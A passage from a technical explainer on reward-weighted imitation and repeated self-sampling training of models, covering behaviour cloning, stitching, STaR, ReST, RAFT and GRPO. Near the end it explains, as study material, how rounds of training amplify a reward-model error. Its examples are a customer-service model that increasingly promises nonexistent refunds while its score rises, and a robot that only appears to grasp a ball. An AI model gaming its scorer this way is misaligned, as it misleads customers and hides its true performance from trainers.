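and the solution is the weighted mean of the logged actions, Σ wᵢaᵢ / Σ wᵢ. Here the mean is 0, which earns 1, more than any other action could. The network has beaten the best supported policy and reached the true optimum, with an action that appears nowhere in the log.

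If the reward is a² instead, both logged actions earn 1 and the fitted mean earns 0, the worst possible result. The two logged actions have equal rewards under either reward function, so they get equal exponential weights and training produces the same network. The mean action earns at least the weighted average of the logged rewards if the reward curve bends downwards between the logged actions, and at most that average if it bends upwards. The log contains no rewards for actions between those two, so it can't show which way the curve bends.

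*Behavior Transformers* (2022) notes that maximum likelihood reduces to squared error when the model is a single bell curve of fixed width. If the network also learns the width, it fits a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An agent that samples from this curve earns 1 − E[a²] = 0 on average, the same as the average in the log. The same holds for any quadratic reward, because the fitted curve has the mean and variance of the weighted data. So the gain from 0 to 1 appears only if the agent always takes the mean action.

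Averaging usually does harm when the demonstrations take two separate routes to a goal. In *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023), a robot had to push a block past an obstacle. Half of the 100 demonstrations went left and half went right, and the cloned policy pushed the block straight into the obstacle. *ABC* (2022) reports both a gain and a failure in one task, where an agent starts in the bottom left corner of a map and has to reach either the top left or the bottom right. When the demonstrations all led to the same corner, the trained policies averaged between 751 and 779 points, while the demonstrations averaged 717 for one corner and 708 for the other. This small gain may come from smoothing out scatter around a single good route. When the data combined both corners, plain cloning earned no meaningful reward.

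Richer models can represent both routes. Diffusion policies, for example, turn random noise into an action through a learned map. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) found that a basic diffusion policy for driving could express both a left and a right turn, but could also be inconsistent in complex city navigation without a set route. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) explain that a smooth map from noise to action still has to pass through the values between the two routes. Suppose the noise follows a standard bell curve, half of it should lead to −1 and half to +1, and the slope of the map never exceeds 10. The map then needs a range of noise values at least 0.18 wide to go from −0.9 to 0.9, and about 7% of the actions land in between. A steeper map reduces this share. Whether these in-between actions are better or worse than the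 logged ones again depends on a part of the reward curve that the log doesn't cover.

### Taking the most common answer

Sampling at temperature τ raises each answer's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. At τ = 1, the model samples from the distribution it has learned. As τ approaches 0, it gives the most probable answer every time.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use the title word for a model that imitates a group of experts and earns a higher average reward than the best of them. They first assume that all the experts answer the same questions equally often. The distribution of an exact copy at τ = 1 is then the average of the experts' distributions, so its reward is the average of their rewards and can't exceed the highest. This is the weighted-mean argument again, with experts in place of logged responses.

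Low temperature can make the model better than every expert by cancelling their errors, but only where those errors are spread across different moves. Suppose each of many players finds the right move in a position 40% of the time and otherwise picks at random among 30 wrong ones. Together their moves put 40% on the right move and 2% on each wrong one. A model that samples from this mixture is right 40% of the time, while one that takes the most common move is always right. But if every player who misses the right move makes the same wrong move, that move gets 60%, and the low-temperature model plays it every time.

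Zhang and colleagues prove that a network trained to copy a single expert can outperform that expert if the expert is usually right but sometimes acts at random. The effect also occurs with several experts who are each perfect on one subset of the questions and random on the rest.

At a low temperature, even a model trained with whole-trajectory weighting can beat the best logged trajectory, because the weights make the better option more common and a low temperature amplifies that difference. In the example with 20 coin tosses, weighting whole runs by their return raised the good option's share at each decision from 50% to 52.5%. A model that sampled in those proportions earned 10.5, but one that always takes the option with the larger share would earn 20 if the shares were exact. With 1,000 logged runs, chance reverses the order at about 6% of decisions, which lowers the average to about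 18.8, still above the 17 that the best logged run typically earns. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, which applies only to policies that choose each action as often as the weighted runs did.

The policy still can't earn more than 20, since the most common action is always a logged one, and lowering the temperature doesn't raise the return in every task. In the two-junction task, extra weight on the up-right run makes a low-temperature policy go up and then right, which earns the usual return of 1. When the task is a single response, a low-temperature policy can't beat the best logged response and may miss it. After plain imitation of the password file, the most common reply is "please contact support", which earns one star. With w = r, the step-by-step instructions have the largest share, so a low-temperature policy gives those and earns five stars.

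### A majority of chess players

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on a dataset of about a billion games played on Lichess, an online chess server, between January and October 2023. They made three training sets by capping the players' ratings at 1000, 1300 and 1500, and trained a transformer with 50 million parameters on each to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The training data didn't include board positions, the rules or the players' ratings, and training used no reward weights. Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and forfeited a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

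At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but neither surpassed its rating cap at high temperatures. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 never surpassed its cap.

Zhang and colleagues attribute that failure to a lack of variety, since moves in common positions varied less in the datasets with higher rating caps. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one. This explanation fits the theory, but three models are weak evidence for it. Another possibility is that a network of this size, playing without a board, reaches its limit near 1500.

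In an analysis of 100 games by the weakest-trained model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. We would expect this if the players mostly move sensibly and lose through occasional blunders of different kinds.

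The result is consistent with the ceiling on trajectories. A player's rating summarises many games, so the model beat the average performance of the best players it copied. The best trajectory in the data is a won game, and no policy can have a higher return than a win. The winning moves may also all be in the data, since the most probable move in a common position is one that many players made. But after about the fifteenth move, most positions occur only once, so the network has to combine the moves players made in similar positions. The chess result therefore probably depends on generalisation as well as on agreement among players. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

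### When the right people do most of the writing

A model can also surpass every contributor without sampling at a low temperature or fitting the data imperfectly. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 10% of cryptography questions correctly, and a cryptographer does the reverse. Over an equal mix of questions, each is right half the time. If each writes 90% of the answers in their own field and 10% in the other's, the answers in the data are right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time in both fields, and so are those of a model that matches the data exactly.

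Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill selection and prove a necessary condition for it with two experts, a and b:

E[(rₐ(x) − r_b(x)) (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

Here rₐ(x) is expert a's average reward on question x, and g(a|x) is the probability that an answer to x in the file comes from a. The better expert on a question must therefore tend to be the one who answers it. In the example, the copy beats both experts but only equals the behaviour average of 82%. So a language model that knows more than any of its authors is weak evidence that imitation can exceed its data.

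Abreu and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2, a small language model, on paragraphs written by simulated experts. The paragraphs were about fictional people and places, so GPT-2 could not have learned the facts beforehand. With 100 experts who each had 20% of the facts right and made independent errors, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but stayed near the experts' level at temperature 1. In the test of skill selection, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts but tended to write about those. With enough experts, accuracy approached 100%, but it fell when the experts wrote more about subjects they did not know.

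### Combinations that no run contains

Stitching is harder because the useful combination may be absent from every run. *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (Lei, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. One logged run goes from A through M to C, and another goes from B through M to D. A user then asks the network to go from A to D. The right first move is towards M, but in the log that move led only to C. A network that learned which actions go with which destinations has no example of going from A to D, and Lei and colleagues argue that it tends to take the other available move, which leads nowhere useful.

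Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, argue that this is a problem of generalisation, which a larger log won't solve. Training pairs each state with a destination reached later in the same run. If each source of data covers only its own routes, some pairs never occur, however many runs the log contains. The usual guarantees for supervised learning don't apply to these pairs, because they assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the training data. Ghugare and colleagues call the ability to handle such pairs combinatorial generalisation.

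Ghugare and colleagues also found that the standard maze benchmarks hardly test this ability, because most of the start and goal pairs used in testing already occur within single logged runs. So they built new datasets in which each data-collecting policy moved only within its own region of a maze, and the test required journeys between regions. The Decision Transformer and RvS both had low success rates. Most were above zero, which the researchers attributed to accidental correlations in the data. Ten times as much data barely helped the Decision Transformer, and adding layers to its network had no effect.

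In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about what networks can do without dynamic programming. Their agents carry boxes to target squares on a small grid. Some use temporal-difference learning, which updates each value estimate from the estimate for the next state. Others use Monte Carlo learning, which fits value estimates to the outcomes that followed and has no explicit mechanism for joining runs.

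In one test, agents trained on moves between neighbouring quarters of the grid and were evaluated on moves between diagonally opposite quarters. With one box, a temporal-difference method was almost perfect, while both Monte Carlo methods did far worse on the diagonal task than in training. With four boxes, the temporal-difference method also fell to zero. An agent that carried one box across too early reached an arrangement it had never seen in training.

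In another test, some boxes began on their targets during training but none did during evaluation. Each arrangement was familiar, and only the combination of start and goal was new. Most of the Monte Carlo methods also stitched well in this test, and larger value networks narrowed the gap between training and evaluation for both kinds of learning. The small network had two layers of 256 units, and the large one had two blocks of four layers with 1,024 units each. Bortkiewicz and colleagues conclude that network size matters more than the choice between the two learning rules.

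The two studies tested different methods, so they don't directly contradict each other. Ghugare and colleagues trained networks to copy logged actions from a fixed dataset. Bortkiewicz and colleagues trained value estimates, chose actions with high estimates, and collected 500 million steps of new experience. Choosing by value is a step of policy improvement, even when the values are plain averages of past outcomes, and new experience adds to the logged data. Neither study tested offline reward-weighted imitation, though Ghugare and colleagues came closer. Their finding on depth suggests that a bigger imitator won't necessarily stitch, but they tested only one architecture on fairly simple mazes.

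A network that stitches in this way can beat the best logged trajectory. If it only joins recorded actions at states that are truly equivalent, it still can't beat the best policy supported by the data. If it uses an action in a state where nobody tried it, it may beat that policy too, or fail badly.

Lei and colleagues' own remedy also depends on generalisation. Their network learns to act for a given destination and a given probability of reaching it, and the user asks for the highest probability that the data support. In their example, they put the chance of reaching D by going up from A at one half. Counting the logged runs would give zero, because the only run that went up from A ended at C. Getting one half requires pooling the two runs at M, so the network that estimates the probabilities has to do the stitching. Lei and colleagues report better results than earlier supervised methods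 on datasets that require stitching, so this pooling evidently works at least sometimes.

### Text, agents and unlogged answers

Bortkiewicz and colleagues point out that an ant walking on paper crosses its own path far more often than a fly in a room does. Text is more extreme than the fly's case, because two conversations never share a state again once they diverge, so any stitching has to come from the network treating different histories alike.

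Suppose one logged conversation diagnoses a customer's problem correctly but explains the repair badly, another gets the diagnosis wrong but explains the repair clearly, and both earn three stars. A network that treats the two diagnoses alike can produce a correct diagnosis followed by a clear explanation. It is just as likely to combine the wrong diagnosis with the bad explanation, as the state-based policy did in the two-junction task.

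Agents that operate software are an intermediate case, since different runs can reach the same screen or the same files. But if the model reads the full transcript, its input still differs between those runs. A designer can make the inputs match by giving the model only the current files, or a summary of them. This makes stitching possible, but it can leave out something important, such as a user's earlier instruction not to touch one of the files.

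A model that generalises across prompts can answer a particular prompt better than any logged answer to it. Suppose that in the company's file, step-by-step instructions earned five stars for questions about passwords, while questions about invoices only ever received "please contact support". A fine-tuned model may give step-by-step answers about invoices as well. Reward weighting helps by favouring the style customers prefer, but whether the steps are correct depends on what the model learned about invoices elsewhere.

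A pretrained model also keeps some probability on answers that are not in the log. An exact fit would reduce this probability to zero, but fine-tuning usually stops well before that. The leftover probability rarely lifts the average reward above the ceiling. In the earlier file of four responses, exponential weights with β = 0.1 gave an expected reward of 0.83, and the best logged response earned 1. If the fine-tuned model follows those weights 90% of the time and its pretrained distribution the other 10%, the pretrained samples would have to earn about 2.5 on average to bring the overall average above 1. Even the unlogged response 5 earns only 2. The leftover probability matters more once someone samples from the model and scores the results, because a rare good answer can then enter the data.

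Abreu and colleagues measured how well a language model combines facts from different experts, which they call skill generalisation. Each question required two facts, such as a person's employer and that employer's birthplace, and no single expert knew both. They trained a model with a billion parameters on the separate facts and on 80,000 combinations that a single expert knew. The model recalled the separate facts almost perfectly but answered only 34% of the new combinations correctly, compared with 20% for guesses based on simple word statistics. Varied phrasing raised this to 37%. Letting the model write down the intermediate step raised it above 60%, because some expert could answer each step. Accuracy also rose steadily with the number of combined examples in training. A network can therefore go beyond its logged answers, but it needs many examples of the kind of combination it has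 to make.

### Putting the missing combination into the data

One remedy is to add the missing combinations to the data. Ghugare and colleagues do this by changing the destinations attached to logged actions. Their method groups similar states, picks a logged action and the destination it led to, and looks for another run that passes near that destination. It then relabels the action with a place that the other run reached later. In the example with A, B, C and D, the move up from A reaches M, which also lies on the run to D, so the method adds an entry to the log that pairs the move up from A with destination D. A network can learn to copy this entry through ordinary supervised training.

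The relabelling improved RvS on five of the six maze tasks and on all four tasks where the agent saw only images. It relies on a measure of distance between states, which can mislead. Two points on opposite sides of a wall can be close together on the map, but a training example that joins them teaches the model a route that doesn't exist.

Hepburn and Montana (2022), in *Model-based trajectory stitching for improved behavioural cloning and its applications*, construct new actions instead. At each step of a logged run, their method looks for a state from another run that could plausibly come next. It switches to that state only if the state is at least as likely as the original next state under a learned model of the environment and has a higher estimated value under a value function. Another network generates the action that connects the two states. The improved run replaces the old one,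 and plain cloning on the new dataset always did better than on the original. The final imitation step doesn't need a value function because the method already used one to build the data.

Both steps are harder for robots that see through cameras. *Needlework* (Ren, Hou and Song, 2026) builds short bridges of up to 23 actions between recorded camera observations. One network proposes action sequences, and a second, the verifier, predicts whether and when each sequence will reach its target. A bridge between two successful runs must also save time. If a run has 200 steps left, and a 15-step bridge leads to a point in another run with 90 steps left, the bridge saves 95 steps. Other bridges lead from failed runs to successful ones. The robot collects no new experience, and the original demonstrations stay in the dataset.

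On a real two-armed robot, the method's success rate was 24 percentage points higher than the strongest alternative's for folding a sweater and 18 points higher for putting a dish in a rack. Each rate comes from 50 trials, so its standard error is up to 7 points. In simulation, the bridges had a higher average success rate than every alternative, including advantage-weighted regression, the form of step-weighted imitation described earlier. The simulated scores are somewhat optimistic for every method, because Ren and colleagues chose the best checkpoint using the same starting positions they tested on.

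In further simulated tests, Ren and colleagues separated the effect of the new actions from the effect of the reweighting that comes with them. They removed every training example that contained a bridge but kept the new weights on the recorded data.

| Task | Full method | Without bridge actions |
|---|---|---|
| Can | 83.6% | 77.2% |
| Square | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Transport | 53.2% | 45.6% |

The bridges therefore contributed something that reweighting could not. A constructed run raises the training ceiling whether or not the robot can carry it out, so the bridges help only if they work in the real environment. When Ren and colleagues replayed the accepted bridges in simulation, between 61% and 78% ended within five centimetres of their targets, depending on the task. Using the same number of bridges without the verifier cut success on Transport from 53.2% to 20.4%. On three other tasks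 with near-optimal demonstrations, the full method gained at most four points over plain cloning, because the demonstrations had few detours to remove.

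## How repeated sampling from the trained model raises the cap

The methods above build missing combinations from old recordings. A trainer can also let the trained model act again and record what it does. Training is then no longer offline, and the best behaviour in the data can improve from one batch to the next.

### A self-sampling round

A self-sampling round has four steps:

1. Sample. The current model π_k answers each prompt, usually several times.
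2. Score. The scorer, which may be an automatic check, human raters or a learned reward model, gives each answer a reward.
3. Weight. Each answer gets a non-negative weight w, or a filter keeps the good answers and drops the rest.
4. Train. A network imitates the weighted answers and becomes π_{k+1}, which supplies the samples for the next round.

Suppose for now that the scorer is always right. Each round is then ordinary reward-weighted imitation, so the earlier proofs hold within it. Under their premises, the new model can't score higher on average than the best item in its training batch. But each batch comes from a better model than the last, so the cap can rise.

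### Repeated rounds on single answers

Call a round exact if the batch is large enough to match the model's own probabilities and the network fits the weighted batch perfectly. One exact round turns π₀ into a policy proportional to π₀w. The next round multiplies by w again, so after k rounds

π_k(y) = π₀(y) w(y)^k / Σ π₀(y′) w(y′)^k

where the sum is over all possible answers y′. A single round on samples from π₀ with the sharper weight w^k gives the same policy. With exponential weights, k rounds at β equal one round at β/k. With a fixed keep-or-discard filter, w^k equals w, so a second exact round changes nothing.

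*On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) gives the average reward after k rounds, when w = r, as Σ π₀ r^(k+1) / Σ π₀ r^k. This average rises towards the highest reward among the answers that π₀ can produce.

Repetition therefore has no advantage over sharper weights when samples are unlimited. Suppose there are only two answers, one with reward 1 and a starting probability of 0.001, and the other with reward 0.5. With w = r, the odds of the better answer double every round.

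| Exact rounds | Probability of the better answer | Average reward | Expected copies in the next 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.52 | 31 |
| 8 | 20.4% | 0.60 | 204 |
| 10 | 50.6% | 0.75 | 506 |
| 12 | 80.4% | 0.90 | 804 |
| 15 | 97.0% | 0.99 | 970 |

The average reward hardly changes in the first five rounds, so a flat curve is weak evidence that a model cannot improve further.

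With 1,000 samples, the first batch has a 37% chance of missing the better answer, however sharp the weights. Running ten rounds of this size doesn't avoid the risk, because if the network fits each batch exactly, an answer missing from one batch has probability zero from then on. The better answer can also appear in the first batch and drop out of a later one, which raises its total chance of disappearing to about 45%. A single batch of 10,000 samples would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of missing it.

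The large single draw, however, contains only about ten copies of the better answer. With the weight w^10, its effective sample size is about 39. If the answer survives ten rounds of 1,000 samples, the last batch contains about 339 copies and has an effective sample size of about 889. The extra copies help if the "answer" is really a kind of answer, such as a correct proof, which can be written in many ways, because a network can learn more about what correct proofs have in common from 339 of them than from ten.

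Repetition saves far more samples when the network generalises across prompts. *RAFT* (2023), short for reward-ranked fine-tuning, trains on the highest-scoring of K answers to each prompt and describes this as repeatedly learning from best-of-K policies. In the ideal case, the network learns to answer any prompt as well as the best of K attempts by the original model. The next round picks the best of K such answers, which is as good as the best of K² original ones, and k rounds match the best of K^k. With K = 4, five rounds use 20 samples per prompt but match the best of 1,024. A network couldn't learn this much from four answers to a single prompt, but it might if it had four answers to each of many thousands of prompts.

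### Combining partial successes

In the two-junction task, a policy that sees only its current position still averages 1 after the first round, but it takes the up-left route a quarter of the time. A new batch of runs therefore includes that route, with its return of 2, which the original log lacked. If the trainer weights these runs by their return, the policy goes up and left with probability three quarters each, and its average rises to 1.5. The next two rounds raise the average to 1.75 and 1.875, halving the distance to 2 each time. A policy that remembers its history would keep copying the two original runs and stay at 1, however many rounds followed.

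To see how the cap moves in the example with 20 coin tosses, suppose the trainer collects 1,000 runs each round and imitates the best 130.

| Round | Typical best run in the batch | New model's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 13.7 |
| 2 | 19 | 16.9 |
| 3 | 20 | 19.3 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 |

No model averages more than the best run in its own batch, but the third model's average exceeds the best run in the original data. The four rounds use 4,000 runs, and 4,000 runs from the original policy would have only a 0.4% chance of including a perfect one. The average still can't rise above 20, because the original policy never chose the third option.

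With step-level weights, each round also re-estimates the values under the new policy. In the earlier example, a safe option is worth 0.6 and the alternative appears to be worth only 0.5, because the original policy chooses at random in the decision that follows it. One round with linear weights corrects that second decision, but the policy still takes the alternative only 45% of the time. In the next batch, the alternative returns 1 whenever the policy takes it, so its share rises to 58% after two rounds, 70% after three and 99% after ten, when the average return is above 0.99.

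If the weights on the estimated values had been very sharp, the policy would never have sampled the alternative again after the first round, and the alternative's estimated value would have stayed at 0.5. Several rounds of mild weighting can therefore succeed on sequences even when one round of sharp weighting fails.

### The convergence theorem

Štrupl and colleagues prove that repeated rounds of this kind reach the best possible policy. Each round applies the one-step formula given earlier. The theorem assumes that:

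- All rewards are positive and bounded, and later rewards count for less.
- Every round uses the exact values of the current policy, and the new policy fits the formula exactly, with no neural network approximating either.
- The starting policy gives a positive probability to every action in every state. (For continuous actions, this is a probability density that varies smoothly enough to be continuous.)

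Under these assumptions, the value of every state converges to its optimum, and the policy concentrates on the best actions.

The proof starts from the fact that the values never fall from one round to the next. They are also bounded, so they converge. After n rounds, the ratio between the probabilities of two actions is their starting ratio multiplied by the ratio of their values in each round. Once the values have nearly converged, the probability of an inferior action relative to the best one shrinks by at least a fixed factor per round, so it goes to zero. In every state, the limiting policy therefore takes the action with the highest value, assuming the same policy is followed afterwards, which is the standard condition for an optimal policy.

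With finitely many states and actions, the remaining error eventually shrinks at least geometrically, but convergence can be slower with continuous actions. Earlier work covered simpler cases. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025) notes that Dayan and Hinton considered a single state with finitely many actions, and that Peters and Schaal considered only immediate rewards.

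A trainer can make all rewards positive by adding a constant, but this slows learning. In the rare-answer example, adding 1 to both rewards makes them 2 and 1.5. The odds of the better answer then grow by only a third per round, and it takes 24 rounds instead of ten to become as likely as the worse one.

Brun and Sun allow rewards of zero and drop the requirement that the starting policy give every action a positive probability. They prove that the updates converge to the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy supports. The proof leaves out states from which the starting policy gets no reward, because the update is undefined there.

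For single answers with rewards between 0 and 1, they also bound the number of rounds. Let D be the starting probability of the best answer and E the ratio of its reward to the second-best. The average reward comes within ε of the maximum once

k ≥ log((1 − D)/(Dε)) / log E

In the rare-answer example, this bound guarantees an average within 0.05 of the maximum after 15 rounds, and the exact formula shows that 14 are enough. If the better answer started at one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the bound would rise to only 25 rounds, but the first batch would have to be a thousand times larger to have the same chance of containing that answer. The bound assumes unlimited samples, so it leaves out the work of sampling, which is usually the larger part. For tasks with many steps and discounted rewards, Brun and Sun's bound on the number of rounds grows as 1/ε^p, where p depends on the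 task.

In theory, repeated sampling raises the cap to the best policy within the starting model's support. A language model's support includes almost every possible answer, so the practical limit depends on which answers appear in the sampled batches.

### Gains in language models, round by round

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied such a loop to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-J wrote a chain of reasoning and an answer for each training problem. The researchers fine-tuned the original model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, then used the fine-tuned model to generate the next batch.

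The model was trained to add numbers with up to five digits. At the start, it got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right and almost none of the longer ones. After 16 rounds, its overall accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model that learned from 10,000 examples without written-out reasoning. In the basic version of the loop, the model did badly on sums of one length until it could do shorter ones well. Later batches therefore contained correct solutions that would hardly ever have appeared in the first, much as in the coin-toss example.

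The basic loop stops improving when the model no longer solves any new training problems. STaR therefore gives the model the correct answer as a hint on each problem it failed, prompts it for reasoning that leads to that answer, and trains it on that reasoning as if there had been no hint. The hints add information that the model could not have sampled on its own. One round with hints raised accuracy on two-digit sums from below 1% to 32%.

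| Test | Before training | STaR without hints | STaR with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 36.6% | 68.8% | 72.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.1% | 10.1% | 10.7% |

On GSM8K, STaR took 36 rounds to reach 10.1% accuracy, and ten more rounds with hints added only 0.6 percentage points. The basic loop ended up training on just 25% of the available problems. STaR is still used as a baseline, for example as the main iterative one in *EpiCaR* (2026).

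In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) simplified reinforced self-training (ReST). They describe ReST as sampling a batch, training on it several times with a rising reward threshold, and then sampling again from the latest model. Their version, ReST-EM, uses pass-or-fail rewards and trains once on each batch, starting from the original model every round. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they generated 32 solutions to each of 7,500 training problems per round and kept at most ten correct ones per problem.

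PaLM 2-L, the larger of the two Google models they trained on MATH, reached 41.0% on the test problems after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many solutions, which matches the total number of samples in three rounds, reached 40.3%, about 1.6 points lower than three rounds. Under the k-round formula, repetition gives no gain when the pass-or-fail filter is fixed, so any real gain must come from something the theory leaves out, such as solutions missing from the first batch. But these appear to be single training runs, and the difference is small enough that chance could explain part of it.

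Most of the improvement on MATH came in the first round. On APPS, a programming benchmark with about a third as many training problems, accuracy fell in the second round. Performance on the training problems kept rising on both benchmarks, so a trainer who watched only those problems would not have known when to stop.

### Filtering compared with policy gradients

Most recent reasoning models learn through policy-gradient methods, which also sample from the current model but draw new batches much more often. GRPO, the most common of these, samples a group of answers to each prompt and weights them as SWiFt does, so it also pushes the model away from below-average answers.

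In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared GRPO with RAFT, which trains only on correct answers. In each iteration, the model generated four new answers to each of 1,024 mathematics problems. They also tested RAFT++, which adds a limited correction for how far the model has moved since it generated the batch, and PPO, an older policy-gradient method that trains an additional network to predict rewards. The table shows average percentage accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

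| Method | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

With the correction, repeated filtering came within a point of GRPO. RAFT++ learned faster at first, but its progress slowed markedly after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a loss of variety in the model's answers, which leaves fewer new solutions to find. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) similarly recommends favouring successes over failures only while the model solves few of its problems.

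Gains also level off because, as the covariance identity shows, reweighting can only exploit differences in reward. Few differences remain once the model gets nearly every answer to a prompt right, and there are none if it gets every answer wrong. Xiong and colleagues found that dropping the prompts with only wrong answers accounted for most of GRPO's advantage over a simpler policy-gradient method. RAFT drops these prompts automatically, because they have no correct answers to imitate.

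In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) found a much larger gap between filtering and GRPO. He trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on a synthetic task, which was to give the result of filtering and transforming a range of integers. He used 73 training prompts that the starting model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. The model scored 67.3% on the test before training, 66.9% after one round of filtering, 70.1% after three rounds and 77.8% after GRPO. Using three rounds instead of one therefore closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap with GRPO.

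The most likely explanation for the two studies' different results is that fresh samples matter a great deal. Xiong and colleagues drew a new batch at every iteration. Chaudhry's repeated filtering sampled from the starting model and then from only two updated ones, whereas GRPO updated the sampling model 300 times. But GRPO also learned from wrong answers and used 19,200 samples instead of about 14,000, so the remaining 7.7 points have several possible causes. The gain of 3.2 points is also uncertain, because Chaudhry added the three-round test after seeing the other results, and repeating an evaluation on a different machine could change a score by up to 2.3 points.

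His control runs are also a reason to be cautious about large improvements in sampled accuracy. When he rewarded the model just for finishing with a clearly stated answer, right or wrong, its accuracy at temperature 1 rose from 42.5% to 60.3%, although its accuracy when it always chose the most probable token fell. Xiong and colleagues also measured accuracy at temperature 1, so some of the early improvement in their table may come from better-formatted answers.

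### Answers the model practically never samples

A model can't learn from a success that never occurs in its batches. Zelikman and colleagues could not get the loop started with GPT-2, an earlier and smaller model, even on arithmetic. Chaudhry sampled 192 answers to each of 100 prompts of mixed difficulty and got no correct answers for five of them.

Researchers can look for new abilities by giving a model many attempts at each problem and counting the problems it solves at least once. With 64 attempts, Chaudhry's starting model solved 98.0% of 100 test problems, and the models trained with GRPO solved between 95.7% and 96.7%. The trained models were far more accurate on single attempts, so training had made occasional successes reliable without detectably enlarging the set of problems the model could solve. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier evidence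 that GRPO can reduce success over many attempts. However, Singh and colleagues found that ReST-EM improved PaLM 2-L at every number of attempts they tried, usually with the largest gain on a single attempt. The effect therefore seems to depend on the model, the task and how long training continues.

Whether training can find a rare answer depends largely on whether partial progress earns a reward. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and the model gets each one right a quarter of the time. Each sample then has about a one-in-a-million chance of being completely correct, and ten rounds of 1,000 samples have only a 1% chance of containing a complete solution. If the scorer rewards each correct step, the model can improve at each step separately, as in the coin-toss example, and complete solutions soon become common. If only complete solutions earn a reward, every sample will probably score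 zero, and training will have nothing to reinforce.

Sampling from a partly completed answer makes a rare ending easier to find. *ReST-RL* (2025) selects promising beginnings of answers, has the model generate new continuations from them, and reports better results than plain GRPO on several programming benchmarks. In the ten-step example, each continuation from five correct steps has about a one in a thousand chance of completing the solution, so 1,000 continuations have a 62% chance of including at least one complete solution. The trainer still needs to recognise a promising beginning before any answer has succeeded.

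## Why new samples bring back dependence on a reward model

Each rating in the chat company's file applies to one answer, so when the trained model writes a different answer to the same question, the file has no rating for it. Offline training can work without a scorer, but each self-sampling round needs one to rate its new answers. The convergence results above assume that this scorer is always right.

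### Where the scores can come from

The company can train a reward model on its old ratings, write an automatic check, or ask people again.

| Scorer | Cost of scoring new answers | Delay | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on old ratings | Computing only, once it is trained | Seconds or less | Misjudges answers unlike those it learned from |
| Automatic check | Little computing, but someone has to write the answer key or tests | Seconds to minutes | Rejects correct answers in unexpected forms, accepts wrong ones that the tests miss |
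| Raters or customers | Wages, or customers' patience | Hours to weeks | Inconsistent ratings, approval of answers that only look good |

A reward model usually learns from comparisons in which raters choose the better of two answers. It learns scores that make those choices likely. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Even a well-trained reward model is weak here, because each round moves the policy further from the answers the reward model learned from.

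Automatic checks exist only where a program can recognise success. *Re-ReST* (2024), which applies self-training to language agents, relies on ground-truth feedback and warns that general language tasks may not provide it. People can judge almost anything, but they are too slow for a method that draws a new batch at every update. They also make mistakes that a model can learn to exploit. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

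A language model used as a judge, like GPT-4o in the ReFit experiments, is as quick as a reward model and has similar weaknesses.

### How rounds magnify a scoring error

Suppose the reward model scores almost every answer correctly but overrates one rare type, a confident promise of a refund that the company doesn't offer.

| Type of answer | Starting share | True reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
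| Ordinary | 69.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 30% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Flawed | 0.1% | 0.1 | 1.2 |

When weights are proportional to reward and each round is exact, each type's share after k rounds is proportional to its starting share times the kth power of its score. The ratio of flawed to good answers grows by a factor of 1.5 every round.

| Round | Share of flawed answers | Average score | True average reward |
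|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 2.0% | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 7 | 5.0% | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 15.8% | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| 15 | 59.3% | 1.04 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 91.7% | 1.17 | 0.16 |

For the first seven rounds the model improves, because good answers replace ordinary ones faster than flawed answers spread. After that the true average falls while the score keeps rising, so a trainer who watched only the score would not notice that the model had become far worse than it was at the start.

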